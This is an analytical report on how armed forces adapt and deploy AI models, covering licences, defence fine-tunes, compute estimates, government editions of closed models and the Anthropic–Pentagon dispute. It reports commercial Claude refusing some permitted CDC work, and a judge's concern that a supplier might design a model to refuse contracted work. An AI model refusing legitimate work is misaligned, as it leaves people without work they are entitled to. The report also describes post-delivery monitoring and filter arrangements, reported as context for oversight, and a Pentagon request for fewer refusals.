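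The Chinese developer DeepSeek has also openly departed from Llama's terms. Since Llama 3.1, Meta has required anyone who distributes a model trained with Llama to put "Llama" at the start of its name. DeepSeek named its model based on Llama 3.3 DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. This breach is trivial compared with military use, but it shows how little a developer may worry about the terms, even when anyone can see the violation.

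Michael McCaul, then chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded to the ChatBIT story by calling for export controls on AI. Such controls would add government penalties to Meta's private contract but would not remove existing copies of its models.

### Open models without a military ban

An army that wants to avoid Meta's conditions can choose another model. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, Mistral-7B from the French company Mistral AI, and many Qwen models are released under the Apache 2.0 licence. That licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the software for any purpose if they pass on the licence and keep the required notices. DeepSeek released R1 under the similarly permissive MIT licence. Neither licence bans military use, so an army needs no exception and a contractor can sell its adapted version. Terms can differ between models from the same company, and Mistral AI has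 released some larger models for research only.

Permissive terms are closer to what "open source" usually means in software. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, requires that people can use an AI system for any purpose without asking permission. Llama does not meet this requirement, partly because of its list of prohibited uses. So if developers keep the bans that critics might want, their models will not qualify as open source.

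Meta's permission may also have little influence on which model an ally chooses. Meta extended that permission to South Korea in September 2025, but the South Korean SALUTE team, which published in 2026, used Qwen, perhaps for its quality, size or licence.

### France and Mistral

Most countries cannot afford to pretrain a model that competes with the best, and some that could try would rather spend the money elsewhere, so they have to decide whose model to adapt. France has the unusual advantage of a domestic company that pretrains large models, and its armed forces have chosen to work with it.

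The French Ministry of the Armed Forces announced in March 2025 that its AI agency, AMIAD, had signed an initial agreement with Mistral AI. A broader three-year agreement followed that December, three months after Meta opened Llama to France. It gives the armed forces and bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission access to Mistral AI's models, software and services (Marchandon, 2026, *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*). Mistral AI said it would install them on France's own infrastructure and fine-tune models on defence data. The ministry has not disclosed the agreement's value.

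Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* attributes France's choice of Mistral to concern about depending on American suppliers, especially since US laws on cloud services and data can apply abroad. This is the outlet's own analysis, but it fits what the ministry has bought. France also has a classified AI supercomputer, Asgard, so it can keep the data, the model and the hardware under national control. The chips are probably an exception, since the leading ones are American designs.

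A framework agreement only makes purchases possible, and there is less information about how the forces use the models. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) lists joint research on robotics, embedded systems and models that handle several kinds of data. Thierry's *Un véritable changement de paradigme* (2026), a Numerama article based on an interview with AMIAD's deputy technical director, lists drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and work on Pendragon, a robotic unit, among the uses of the partnership. The work ranges from office tasks to controlling machines in the field, and it is unclear how far each project has progressed.

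Other European governments may regard a French model as foreign. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reports that France failed to win European funding for Arcadia, a military command-and-control project involving Mistral AI, Thales and Safran, apparently because the project was too French. Its shortlisted rivals brought together manufacturers from several countries. Luxembourg has been more receptive. In June 2025 it signed a partnership with Mistral AI that includes its defence ministry, according to Sacra's *Mistral Joins Europe's Sovereign AI Stack*.

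Governments can also use Mistral AI's models without a partnership of this kind. The company released Large 4 in October 2026. According to Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026), organisations can run the model on their own servers. Mistral advertises the model's coding and cyber-defence abilities.

### Adapting Mistral-7B to French defence

AMIAD has also supplied material to outside researchers. In the EvalLLM2025 challenge, teams adapted language models to defence, using either the organisers' documents alone or those documents plus other data. *O_FT@EvalLLM2025* (Rousseau, Perroux and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team from the telecoms company Orange and the newspaper Ouest-France adapted Mistral-7B.

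The organisers provided almost 9,000 documents, including pages from the ministry's website, doctrine, regulations and Wikipedia articles. After cleaning, these came to about 49 million tokens. For the version of the challenge that allowed outside data, the team added 10,910 press articles, or about 12 million tokens. The team then used OpenAI models to write about 128,000 questions or requests, with answers, based on passages from both collections. So an exercise in adapting a French model to French defence relied on closed American models to write most of the training examples. That step would be hard to repeat with classified documents.

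Rousseau and colleagues trained six versions, some with fine-tuning alone and others with continued pretraining first. The table compares three of them with the original model and with GPT-4o-mini, a small closed model from OpenAI. The first four columns of scores come from tests based on the organisers' documents, and the last comes from a general test in French.

| Model | Multiple choice | Factual questions | Acronyms | Summaries (0–5) | General knowledge |
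|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Mistral-7B | 57.5% | 5.6% | 3.9% | 3.24 | 48.6% |
| Fine-tuning only | 65.4% | 9.2% | 3.9% | 3.93 | 49.5% |
| Continued pretraining, then defence examples | 65.5% | 13.2% | 15.6% | 2.66 | 42.3% |
| Continued pretraining, then defence, press and general examples | 65.6% | 11.3% | 14.8% | 3.66 | 42.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.1% | 9.6% | 10.9% | 3.83 | 76.8% |

Continued pretraining helped the model recall facts and acronyms, but it made the summaries worse. Some models' output was rambling or repetitive. Adding press examples and about 5,900 general ones in French mostly fixed these problems, though general knowledge scores stayed about six points below the original model's. Fine-tuning alone avoided that loss but taught the model fewer facts.

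The gains are probably smaller in practice than they look. The test questions came from the same process as the training examples, which favours models trained on that style of question. Continued pretraining also used all the organisers' text, including the passages behind the test questions, so the factual scores measure a model's recall of documents it was trained on. Even so, the best version correctly answered only about one in eight factual questions. An army that needed reliable facts would do better to add retrieval. People outside the project who compared the answers also complained that those from the adapted models were too brief.

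The work needed few resources. The team used eight Nvidia H200 chips and estimated that training the most elaborate version took about 30 kilowatt-hours of electricity, roughly half the capacity of a typical electric car's battery. Writing its training examples took about twice as much, though this estimate is rougher because OpenAI does not disclose how its models are built.

### Should Meta have given permission?

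The best argument for the permission is that the ban mainly restrained people who respected it. Chinese researchers could use Llama anyway, so continuing to exclude American and allied forces would have given up the benefits without keeping them from anyone else. Kaplan also mentions that open weights let armed forces keep sensitive data to themselves. Permissively licensed models offer the same advantage, but there were fewer good American ones in 2024.

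Clegg's argument about standards has less support so far. Companies still argue, in an industry letter published by Microsoft (2026), that open-weight AI can extend American technological leadership. But the SALUTE team built on Qwen, and the French ministry turned to Mistral AI. A country that wants an independent supplier or a better model has little reason to choose Llama just because Meta allows its military use.

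Critics object that Meta set aside a rule it had presented as a safety measure. Assaad (2024), in *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software*, argues that the decision appears to contradict the company's own policy, and that people who use Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp may unknowingly contribute to military programmes. The concern about data is reasonable, because Meta has not fully disclosed what it trained Llama on, a military derivative inherits whatever the base model learned, and the people who wrote that material had no say in its military use. However, Assaad also suggests that Llama improves through continuing interaction with the public, which is not true of a copy already downloaded to a military network.

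Meta's ban on military use was at least consistent when it applied to every army, even if Meta could not enforce it. Now Meta decides which armies may use Llama, and consults the US government before adding more. This sets a precedent, and other developers that prohibit military use can expect pressure to make similar exceptions. Allied governments also have a practical reason to be wary of building on Llama, because the terms of their permission are not public and Meta might later narrow or withdraw it, a risk they would not face with a model under Apache 2.0.

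## What are the government-only editions of closed models?

The most capable American models are closed, so armed forces cannot download them the way Chinese researchers downloaded Llama. The Pentagon buys government editions instead. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, all offer one. These editions differ most clearly from the public products in where the model runs, who can see what users type and, at least for Claude, which requests it refuses. The companies have disclosed much less about any retraining.

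### How a closed model reaches a secure network

When an ordinary customer asks ChatGPT or Claude a question, the question travels over the internet to computers that the developer runs or rents. An officer working with classified files can't use a service like that, because the question could carry secrets off the network. So a cloud company hosts a copy of the model's weights in a Pentagon-approved environment separate from the developer's ordinary service, and questions and answers stay inside that environment.

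The Pentagon grades these environments by Impact Level. IL5 is the highest grade for sensitive unclassified data. IL6 covers secret data, and IL7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The grade concerns how well the environment protects data, so a model at IL6 may be no more accurate than the same model on the public internet.

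The fullest public description of what happens next comes from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gives a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. The cloud provider and the Pentagon then test the model's security and run their own evaluations, using prompts that resemble real work. They compare the answers with reference results from other models and people. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.

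After approval, Anthropic can't patch the model the way a software company patches a program. To change it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which then goes through testing and approval again. Secure networks therefore probably often run older models than the public can use.

### Who controls the model after delivery

Once Claude is on a Pentagon system, Anthropic cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov, the edition for national security users, has a monitoring tool that gives each prompt a risk score, but the tool cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Anthropic's usage policy still applies as a contract, but the company has no technical means of enforcing it.

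OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a different arrangement for classified networks. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) OpenAI offers its models there only through the cloud and runs the safety filters itself. The filters include classifiers, models trained to recognise prohibited uses, which OpenAI can update after delivery. OpenAI employees with security clearances also help the government use the system. The company argues that this lets it check for itself that nobody uses its models for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes automated decisions. It also criticises other AI companies for relying mainly on usage policies, a criticism that fits the court's description of Claude Gov quite well.

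OpenAI's arrangement does appear to give a supplier more control, but the contract terms are looser than OpenAI's summary suggests. They allow all lawful uses and bar the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. OpenAI says a later change in the law would not loosen these limits, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today. But the passage OpenAI published includes a date that clearly fixes the version only for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

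OpenAI also argues that a cloud service cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because such a weapon would need to carry the model on board. This is plausible for a drone that has to work without a connection, but a cloud model can still be used for targeting. Claude was already running on classified networks inside Maven, a military software system from the contractor Palantir. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's models in its bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's tools had played a part in a strike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the war. He said he did not know, which is believable given how little Anthropic can see of how its models are used.

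Hundreds of Google employees raised the same problem when they urged their chief executive to refuse classified work, the Miami Herald reported. They warned that harmful uses could occur without their knowledge.

### What is different in each edition

*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) and *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describe the editions on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. The table also lists Claude Gov, which was never on that platform, and ChatGPT Gov, an earlier OpenAI product for government agencies in general.

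| Edition | Where users get it | Known differences from the public product |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | Partner companies' platforms, since March 2025 | Accepts some work the commercial model may refuse; monitoring cannot block requests; more permissive usage policy |
| ChatGPT Gov | Agencies' own Microsoft cloud, since January 2025 | The agency hosts it and manages its security |
| Gemini for Government | GenAI.mil, since December 2025 | Secure hosting at IL5 |
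| ChatGPT Mil | GenAI.mil, since 31 August 2026 | Secure hosting at IL5; data stay inside and do not train OpenAI's models |
| Grok for Government | GenAI.mil, since 31 August 2026 | Secure hosting at IL5 |

Claude Gov is the only government edition for which there is good evidence that the model itself behaves differently. Anthropic trained it to work with classified material, which the commercial Claude may refuse to handle. This difference might matter because in 2025 the commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the agency thought Anthropic had restricted the model maliciously or carelessly.

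Some apparent changes to the model are changes to the rules for using it. By January 2026 the usage policy for Pentagon work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

ChatGPT Mil seems much closer to the ordinary product. It offers chat, file uploads, projects and custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot saved for a repeated task. A person familiar with OpenAI's work gave filling out travel forms as an example. Grok for Government lets users choose between fast answers and longer reasoning, and the Pentagon suggests using it for market research and managing supplies. Neither Vincent nor Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions any change to the weights of Gemini, ChatGPT or Grok. The companies may have changed them without announcing it, but secure hosting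 alone would be enough to produce the editions the Pentagon describes.

A government edition can also be less useful than the commercial product. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), a US official said that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home could replace four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil had no API access, could not work inside an email inbox and did not let users build agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. This is one person's estimate, but the missing connections to other software could plausibly explain a large gap.

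### The contracts and the users

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced the first large awards on 14 July 2025. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each received an agreement worth up to $200 million, though the Pentagon may have spent much less.

The awards paid for more than access to a chatbot. The Intercept sued for the contract documents and obtained over 400 pages, many heavily redacted. All four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses that ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting", and to exchange information with the Pentagon. The military could give the companies test datasets and briefings on its missions and threats, to inform how they developed and released their technology. The companies would report how their newest models performed, join simulated exercises and forecast the risks of future systems. Heidy Khlaaf,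 chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the dangers of their own products.

The Pentagon hoped this exchange would help refine the companies' leading models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Military needs could therefore shape the next general-purpose model as well as a special edition, even without any training on classified data. If so, the computing used would be included in the general model's total, and outsiders could not tell how much of it served a military purpose.

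On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified IL6 and IL7 networks. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Not all eight agreements were for government editions of closed models. Nvidia and the start-up Reflection make open models, according to AP's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (2026), which appeared before Oracle joined. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research and engineering, described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies. Some of the eight already had contracts, while others were still working out the details, and Breaking Defense notes that the Pentagon gave no dates or prices. The announcement shows which suppliers the Pentagon wanted on these networks, but not which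 models were running there.

Use of GenAI.mil is easier to measure because the Pentagon publishes user numbers. The platform opened in December 2025 with Gemini, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told all staff to log in and use AI every day. By May, 1.3 million people had used it. By the end of August the total was 1.7 million, more than half of a workforce of about 3 million.

Those totals are weak evidence of how much people rely on it. In the first five months users entered "tens of millions" of prompts, or somewhere between 15 and 75 each, which is fewer than four a week even at the high end. The Pentagon also reported hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform, although the official who spoke to Vincent had been unable to build any. Perhaps the Pentagon counts simple saved assistants as agents, while the official meant software that can act in other programs.

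### The disputed clause on refusals

One of the released documents suggests that the Pentagon wanted OpenAI to change how its model behaved. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a file labelled P00003, an amendment to the July 2025 agreement, includes a clause seeking a version with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an amendment numbered P00003.

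OpenAI denies accepting the clause. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the file appeared to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI had rejected the wording and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. The Pentagon also called the file a draft.

There are reasons to doubt this explanation. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the files it received is marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the file was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. However, government offices do release the wrong file by mistake, and a draft could easily have the same number as the final amendment, so the signature of 6 February does not settle the matter. An unredacted copy of the signed amendment would probably settle it.

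According to both accounts, the Pentagon asked for fewer refusals, but it is uncertain whether OpenAI promised them. OpenAI said on 28 February that it would not give the Pentagon models without safety training, but that statement was about a later agreement for classified networks. The clause also does not specify how OpenAI would reduce refusals, which it could do by retraining the model, rewriting its standing instructions or loosening a separate filter.

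OpenAI's limits on use would still apply if the model rarely refused requests, but enforcing them would depend more on the contract, the filters and OpenAI's staff. The agreement of 27 February has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it. The Intercept found no such section in the documents about Google and xAI. That is weak evidence of laxer oversight, because the government had not yet released those companies' contracts for classified networks.

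### The Anthropic dispute

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested whether a supplier can restrict what armed forces do with a model they already have. In autumn 2025 the two sides were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil when the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do.

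Michael later explained the Pentagon's resistance by saying that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of these bans. Few commanders would want to depend on such a call during an operation. Anthropic denies ever seeking a role in approving operations.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the same day that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers that might enable sabotage or spying. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

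The Pentagon argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing to support this, since Anthropic cannot access a model after delivering it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. On 27 August the court ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI.

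The other case went to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. At a hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the company might justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, quoted in Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse national security work that the Pentagon believed its contract allowed.

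The two courts reached opposite results despite similar views of the technology. Anthropic can't control a model once it has delivered it, though it fully controls how it trains the next one. Testing before approval makes a hidden restriction less likely to go unnoticed, but a model may still behave unexpectedly in untested situations. That risk exists with every supplier, so the case for singling out Anthropic depends on whether the Pentagon had good reason to distrust it. The evidence that it did is thin. On 4 March, a day after the Pentagon formally made the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

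Anthropic had more power to refuse a contract than to enforce a policy. It declined to provide Claude on the Pentagon's terms, and the Pentagon switched to other models. Michael told reporters in September that about 90% of classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also admitted that the Pentagon had been wrong to depend on a single model. The ban may never have been complete, since Breaking Defense mentions reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

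OpenAI has more technical control than Anthropic had because it runs its own filters, and it could end its contract if the government broke the terms. But it has the same customer, which now has several other suppliers, so a company that blocks a use the Pentagon considers lawful can expect to lose the work.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the proceedings, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. Morse argues that the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

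### How much training compute an edition adds

The models behind these editions very likely exceeded the EU's training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Making a government edition may add nothing to a model's training compute, because neither copying the weights to a secure data centre nor switching off a separate filter requires training.

Changing the refusals that a model learned in training usually does take some fine-tuning. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model that uses a trillion parameters for each token, and does so on 100 million tokens. The usual formula gives

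6 × (1 × 10^12) × (1 × 10^8) = 6 × 10^20 FLOP,

which is less than one ten-thousandth of the EU threshold. Answering questions from 1.7 million people takes a lot of computing as well, but a threshold for training compute doesn't count it.

A regulator would know which company to ask about a government edition, which is often not true of a military derivative of an open-weight model. But the amount of training compute would give the regulator no reason to ask, because Claude and Claude Gov could have used nearly the same amount even though Claude Gov accepts requests that Claude refuses. Safety tests of the public model could then be a poor guide to how the government edition behaves on a classified network.

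## How much computing does a military fine-tune take?

Companies do not publish the training records behind their government editions, but some teams that adapted open-weight models have published theirs. SALUTE, the South Korean project that adapted an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to American military material, provides the most complete budget. Training took about 166 hours of chip time on two or three Nvidia B200 chips, which would cost about $1,100 to rent. It used at most 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than one seven-thousandth of the EU threshold.

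### Where SALUTE's chip time went

Park and colleagues drew about three-quarters of their official publications from the Marine Corps and the Army. They had a larger Qwen model grade 15,000 passages, trained a much smaller model to imitate the grades, and removed the lowest-scoring 15% of the collection. News articles and press releases from the American armed forces and the British defence ministry supplied 164,000 of the 255,000 question-and-answer pairs.

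The table shows the chip time for each stage. One chip-hour is one chip running for an hour.

| Stage | Training material | Chips | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 107 million tokens of doctrine and 10 million of web text, one pass | 2 | 4 |
| Fine-tuning, first round | 255,000 defence pairs and 939,000 general ones, two passes | 2 | 80 |
| Fine-tuning, second round | The same defence pairs and 100,000 general ones, one pass | 2 | 22 |
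| Preference training | 19,000 defence comparisons and 273,000 general ones, one pass | 3 | 60 |

If the stages ran back to back, the whole job took about three days.

The defence material accounts for little of this computing. A defence question and its answer average about 175 tokens together, so one pass through all 255,000 pairs is about 45 million tokens. Three passes through the pairs and one through the doctrine total about 240 million tokens. Training a model of this size on that many tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 1% of the most computing the project could have used.

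Much of the remaining work went into general examples. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned the model on defence pairs alone, it averaged 56.0 on a set of general tests, compared with 61.7 when they included general examples. Including them also raised its score on multiple-choice defence questions from 81.6% to 85.1%.

Preference training takes a lot of computing resources for a different reason. The model has to process both answers in each pair, and the usual method also runs a frozen copy of the model on them for comparison. This stage needed up to 174 gigabytes of memory on each of three chips.

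### From chip-hours to FLOP

For continued pretraining, the usual formula gives

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (117 × 10^6) ≈ 6 × 10^18 FLOP.

Applying it to the later stages would require the length of all the general examples, so chip time is a simpler guide to the whole project. Nvidia rates the B200 at about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that most teams use for this kind of training. If the chips had run at that speed throughout, the total would be

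166 × 3,600 × (2.25 × 10^15) ≈ 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP.

This is an upper bound, because no training run keeps its chips at peak speed. They spend some of their time waiting for numbers from memory or results from other chips, and they may sit idle while the software loads data or saves the model. At peak speed, the four chip-hours of continued pretraining would have performed 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP, more than five times what the formula gives, so the chips apparently ran at about 17% of their peak.

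At that efficiency, the whole project used about 2 × 10^20 FLOP. This figure is rough because the efficiency probably varied. The first round of fine-tuning processed about 30,000 examples per chip-hour, and the second only about 16,000.

The gap can be much wider. The US Army's first version of TRACLM had 3 billion parameters and was trained on one pass through about 80 million tokens, which takes about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. Ruiz and Sell report that the training used 16 older V100 chips for 18 hours. Running at peak speed for that long, the chips would have done about ninety times as much computation. Chip-hours measure what a team had to pay for, but estimates of training compute based on them can be far too high.

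Even at the upper bound, adapting the model for SALUTE added less than 0.1% to the computing used to train the base model. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which implies roughly 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP for this model.

### What the run would cost

*NVIDIA B200 Pricing*, a survey of list prices by the cloud company Beam, gives a median of $6.70 per chip-hour across 20 providers. At that rate, 166 chip-hours cost about $1,100. Amazon Web Services charges $14.24 per chip-hour, so the same work would cost about $2,400. Its listing is for a machine with eight B200s, so a team that rented the machine for three days and left most of the chips idle would pay about $8,300.

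Regular customers may pay less, since Beam left out reserved and spare-capacity rates. There is no single market price, so SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes estimating one from many sellers' quotes and surveys of contract prices. But no plausible rate would make this project expensive. Its eight researchers' salaries surely cost far more than the chips. The researchers may not have paid for all the chips themselves, because they acknowledge support from a South Korean government programme for GPU use.

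### What the computing bought

Park and colleagues tested the models on 973 multiple-choice questions and 2,638 open-ended ones, based on passages they had kept out of the training data. The adapted model, Salute-LLM, answered 86.0% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, up from 72.0% for the base model. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 92.2% without special military training.

The 14-point gain overstates the benefit to an army choosing between finished chatbots, because Alibaba's own chat version of the same model scored 77.3%, about nine points below the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning still helped more than switching to a larger model would have, since a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters scored only 78.1%.

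Another AI model graded the answers to the open-ended questions on a scale of 0 to 100. Salute-LLM averaged 64.5, compared with 56.0 for the base model and 72.3 for GPT-5. Two people with defence experience also graded answers to 100 of these questions. They gave Salute-LLM 62.8, the larger Qwen model 59.5 and Alibaba's chat version 55.4, so the improvement does not seem to be only a result of how the AI model grades.

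However, the test favours Salute-LLM. The larger Qwen model generated the training questions and answers as well as the test questions and reference answers, so Salute-LLM had been trained on the style that the test rewards. Five practitioners from a defence company checked 400 of the questions and accepted them all, but a question could fail one criterion, such as factual accuracy, and still pass.

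Park and colleagues also left out stages to measure how much each one contributed. The chip-hours in the next table are estimates that use each stage's time in the main run for every version. The general scores in the first two rows omit a test of instruction-following, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

| Stages | Chip-hours | Open-ended | Multiple choice | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
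| None (base model) | 0 | 56.0 | 72.0% | 64.0 |
| Continued pretraining | 4 | 60.7 | 78.5% | 63.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 102 | 62.1 | 80.3% | 61.1 |
| Continued pretraining and fine-tuning | 106 | 63.5 | 85.1% | 61.7 |
| Fine-tuning and preference training | 162 | 63.5 | 84.6% | 64.6 |
| All three | 166 | 64.5 | 86.0% | 64.7 |

Four chip-hours of training on doctrine, about $27 at the median rental rate, produced almost half of the multiple-choice gain. But the training stages partly duplicate each other, so their gains do not add up. Training on doctrine first added only 1.4 points for a model that also went through fine-tuning and preference training.

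Preference training took more than a third of the chip time and added less than one point on the multiple-choice test, a gain of nine questions that could easily be chance. It more clearly helped restore general ability, which had slipped during fine-tuning. The finished model averaged 63.4 on the five general tests given to both models, against 64.0 for the base model. An army that only wanted answers about doctrine could probably skip preference training and save $400.

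Park and colleagues also tried retrieval instead of training, giving Alibaba's chat version three passages with each question. The model's multiple-choice score rose from 77.3% to 80.9% and its open-ended average from 55.2 to 60.4. Both gains were smaller than Salute-LLM's from training. The model also took 3.9 seconds per question instead of 0.4.

Park and colleagues removed the passages behind the test questions from both the training data and the search index. This is fair as a test of general defence knowledge, but it takes away the main advantage of retrieval, which is finding the document that contains the answer. An army would index all of its manuals, so retrieval would probably do better in practice. The army could also add retrieval to a fine-tuned model, which Park and colleagues did not test.

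### Estimates for other military models

Other projects seem to have used similar or smaller amounts of computing. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that the American company EdgeRunner AI adapted from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to run on military laptops and other local machines. The paper gives the number of training records but not the chips or hours used, and ChatBIT's developers disclosed even less. The estimates below therefore depend on assumptions about how long the training records are.

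| Model | Reported | Assumed | Estimated FLOP | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACLM, third version | 7 billion parameters; 800,000 pairs, three passes; four A100 chips for 26 hours | 200 tokens per pair; peak of 300 trillion operations per second per chip | 2 × 10^19 | 1.1 × 10^20 |
| EdgeRunner 20B | 1.6 million records, ten passes; sequences of 4,096 tokens | 200 tokens per record; 3.6 billion parameters used per token | 7 × 10^19 | 1.4 × 10^21 |
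| ChatBIT | 13 billion parameters; about 100,000 dialogues | 500 tokens per dialogue; three passes | 1 × 10^19 | 5 × 10^19 |

The 200-token assumption comes from SALUTE, whose pairs are slightly shorter. ChatBIT's training dialogues probably ran over several turns, so 500 tokens seems more reasonable for them. The parameter count for EdgeRunner 20B is lower than the name suggests because it is built on gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its roughly 21 billion parameters for each token.

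The upper bound for TRACLM is the most computing its chips could have done at peak speed. The bound for EdgeRunner 20B counts every record as filling a whole training sequence. The bound for ChatBIT counts every dialogue as filling the 2,048 tokens that the original LLaMA could handle at once, but it still assumes three passes through the training data.

These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three, and the one for ChatBIT by more, but they suggest that ChatBIT needed roughly a day on a single A100 running at half its peak speed. A university department could provide that much computing, so export controls on advanced chips would hardly have hindered a project of this size.

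### What the totals leave out

Published computing figures usually cover only the run that produced the final model. For comparison, Park and colleagues also trained versions without certain stages, without the general examples, and with more or less filtering of the doctrine. If each stage took as long as in the main run, training these versions took roughly 230 chip-hours, more than training the final model.

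The hidden share of computing was probably larger at EdgeRunner AI. FitzGerald and colleagues did more than 40 full fine-tuning runs to find good settings, most with a single pass through the data. If these runs used the whole dataset, they took at least four times as much computing as the final run, which made ten passes. A project's total computing may therefore be several times the published figure.

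Preparing training data with a larger model can also take a lot of computing time. For the third version of TRACLM, Ruiz and Sell used Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral AI, to write Army questions and answers and then judge them, with up to ten attempts at each. The whole process took almost 72 hours, of which training took 26 and the writing and judging took the rest.

The Qwen model that wrote SALUTE's 255,000 answers has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token, with about two operations per parameter. If it read four passages of about 600 tokens before each answer, it used about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, two-thirds as much as continued pretraining. This estimate excludes writing the questions, grading the passages and producing the flawed answers for preference training.

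Some of this work does not improve the model. FitzGerald and colleagues had the larger gpt-oss-120b write out reasoning for every training example, but training on that reasoning made their model worse, so they left it out of the final version.

Running the finished model can soon take more computing than training it. In one cost scenario, FitzGerald and colleagues assume that a user asks 25 questions each working day. Each question involves about 13,500 tokens, including documents and earlier conversation. A model the size of Salute-LLM would need about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per user per year, so a year of use by a thousand people would take as much computing as the upper bound for SALUTE's entire training.

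Agents need far more computing. In another scenario, a user gives an agent 25 research tasks a day, each of which takes about 650,000 tokens. About 20 such users would match the same bound within a year. Software can reduce the computing by storing processed text instead of reprocessing it at every step, but it would still take a few hundred users at most to match the bound. When the model runs on soldiers' own laptops, the computing is also spread across machines that nobody is likely to count.

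### How reinforcement learning raises the bill

The computing needed for fine-tuning grows more slowly than the size of the base model. DeepSeek's R1 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so training it on SALUTE's material would take less than five times as many FLOP as the original fine-tune. But the training would need far more memory, and therefore many more chips.

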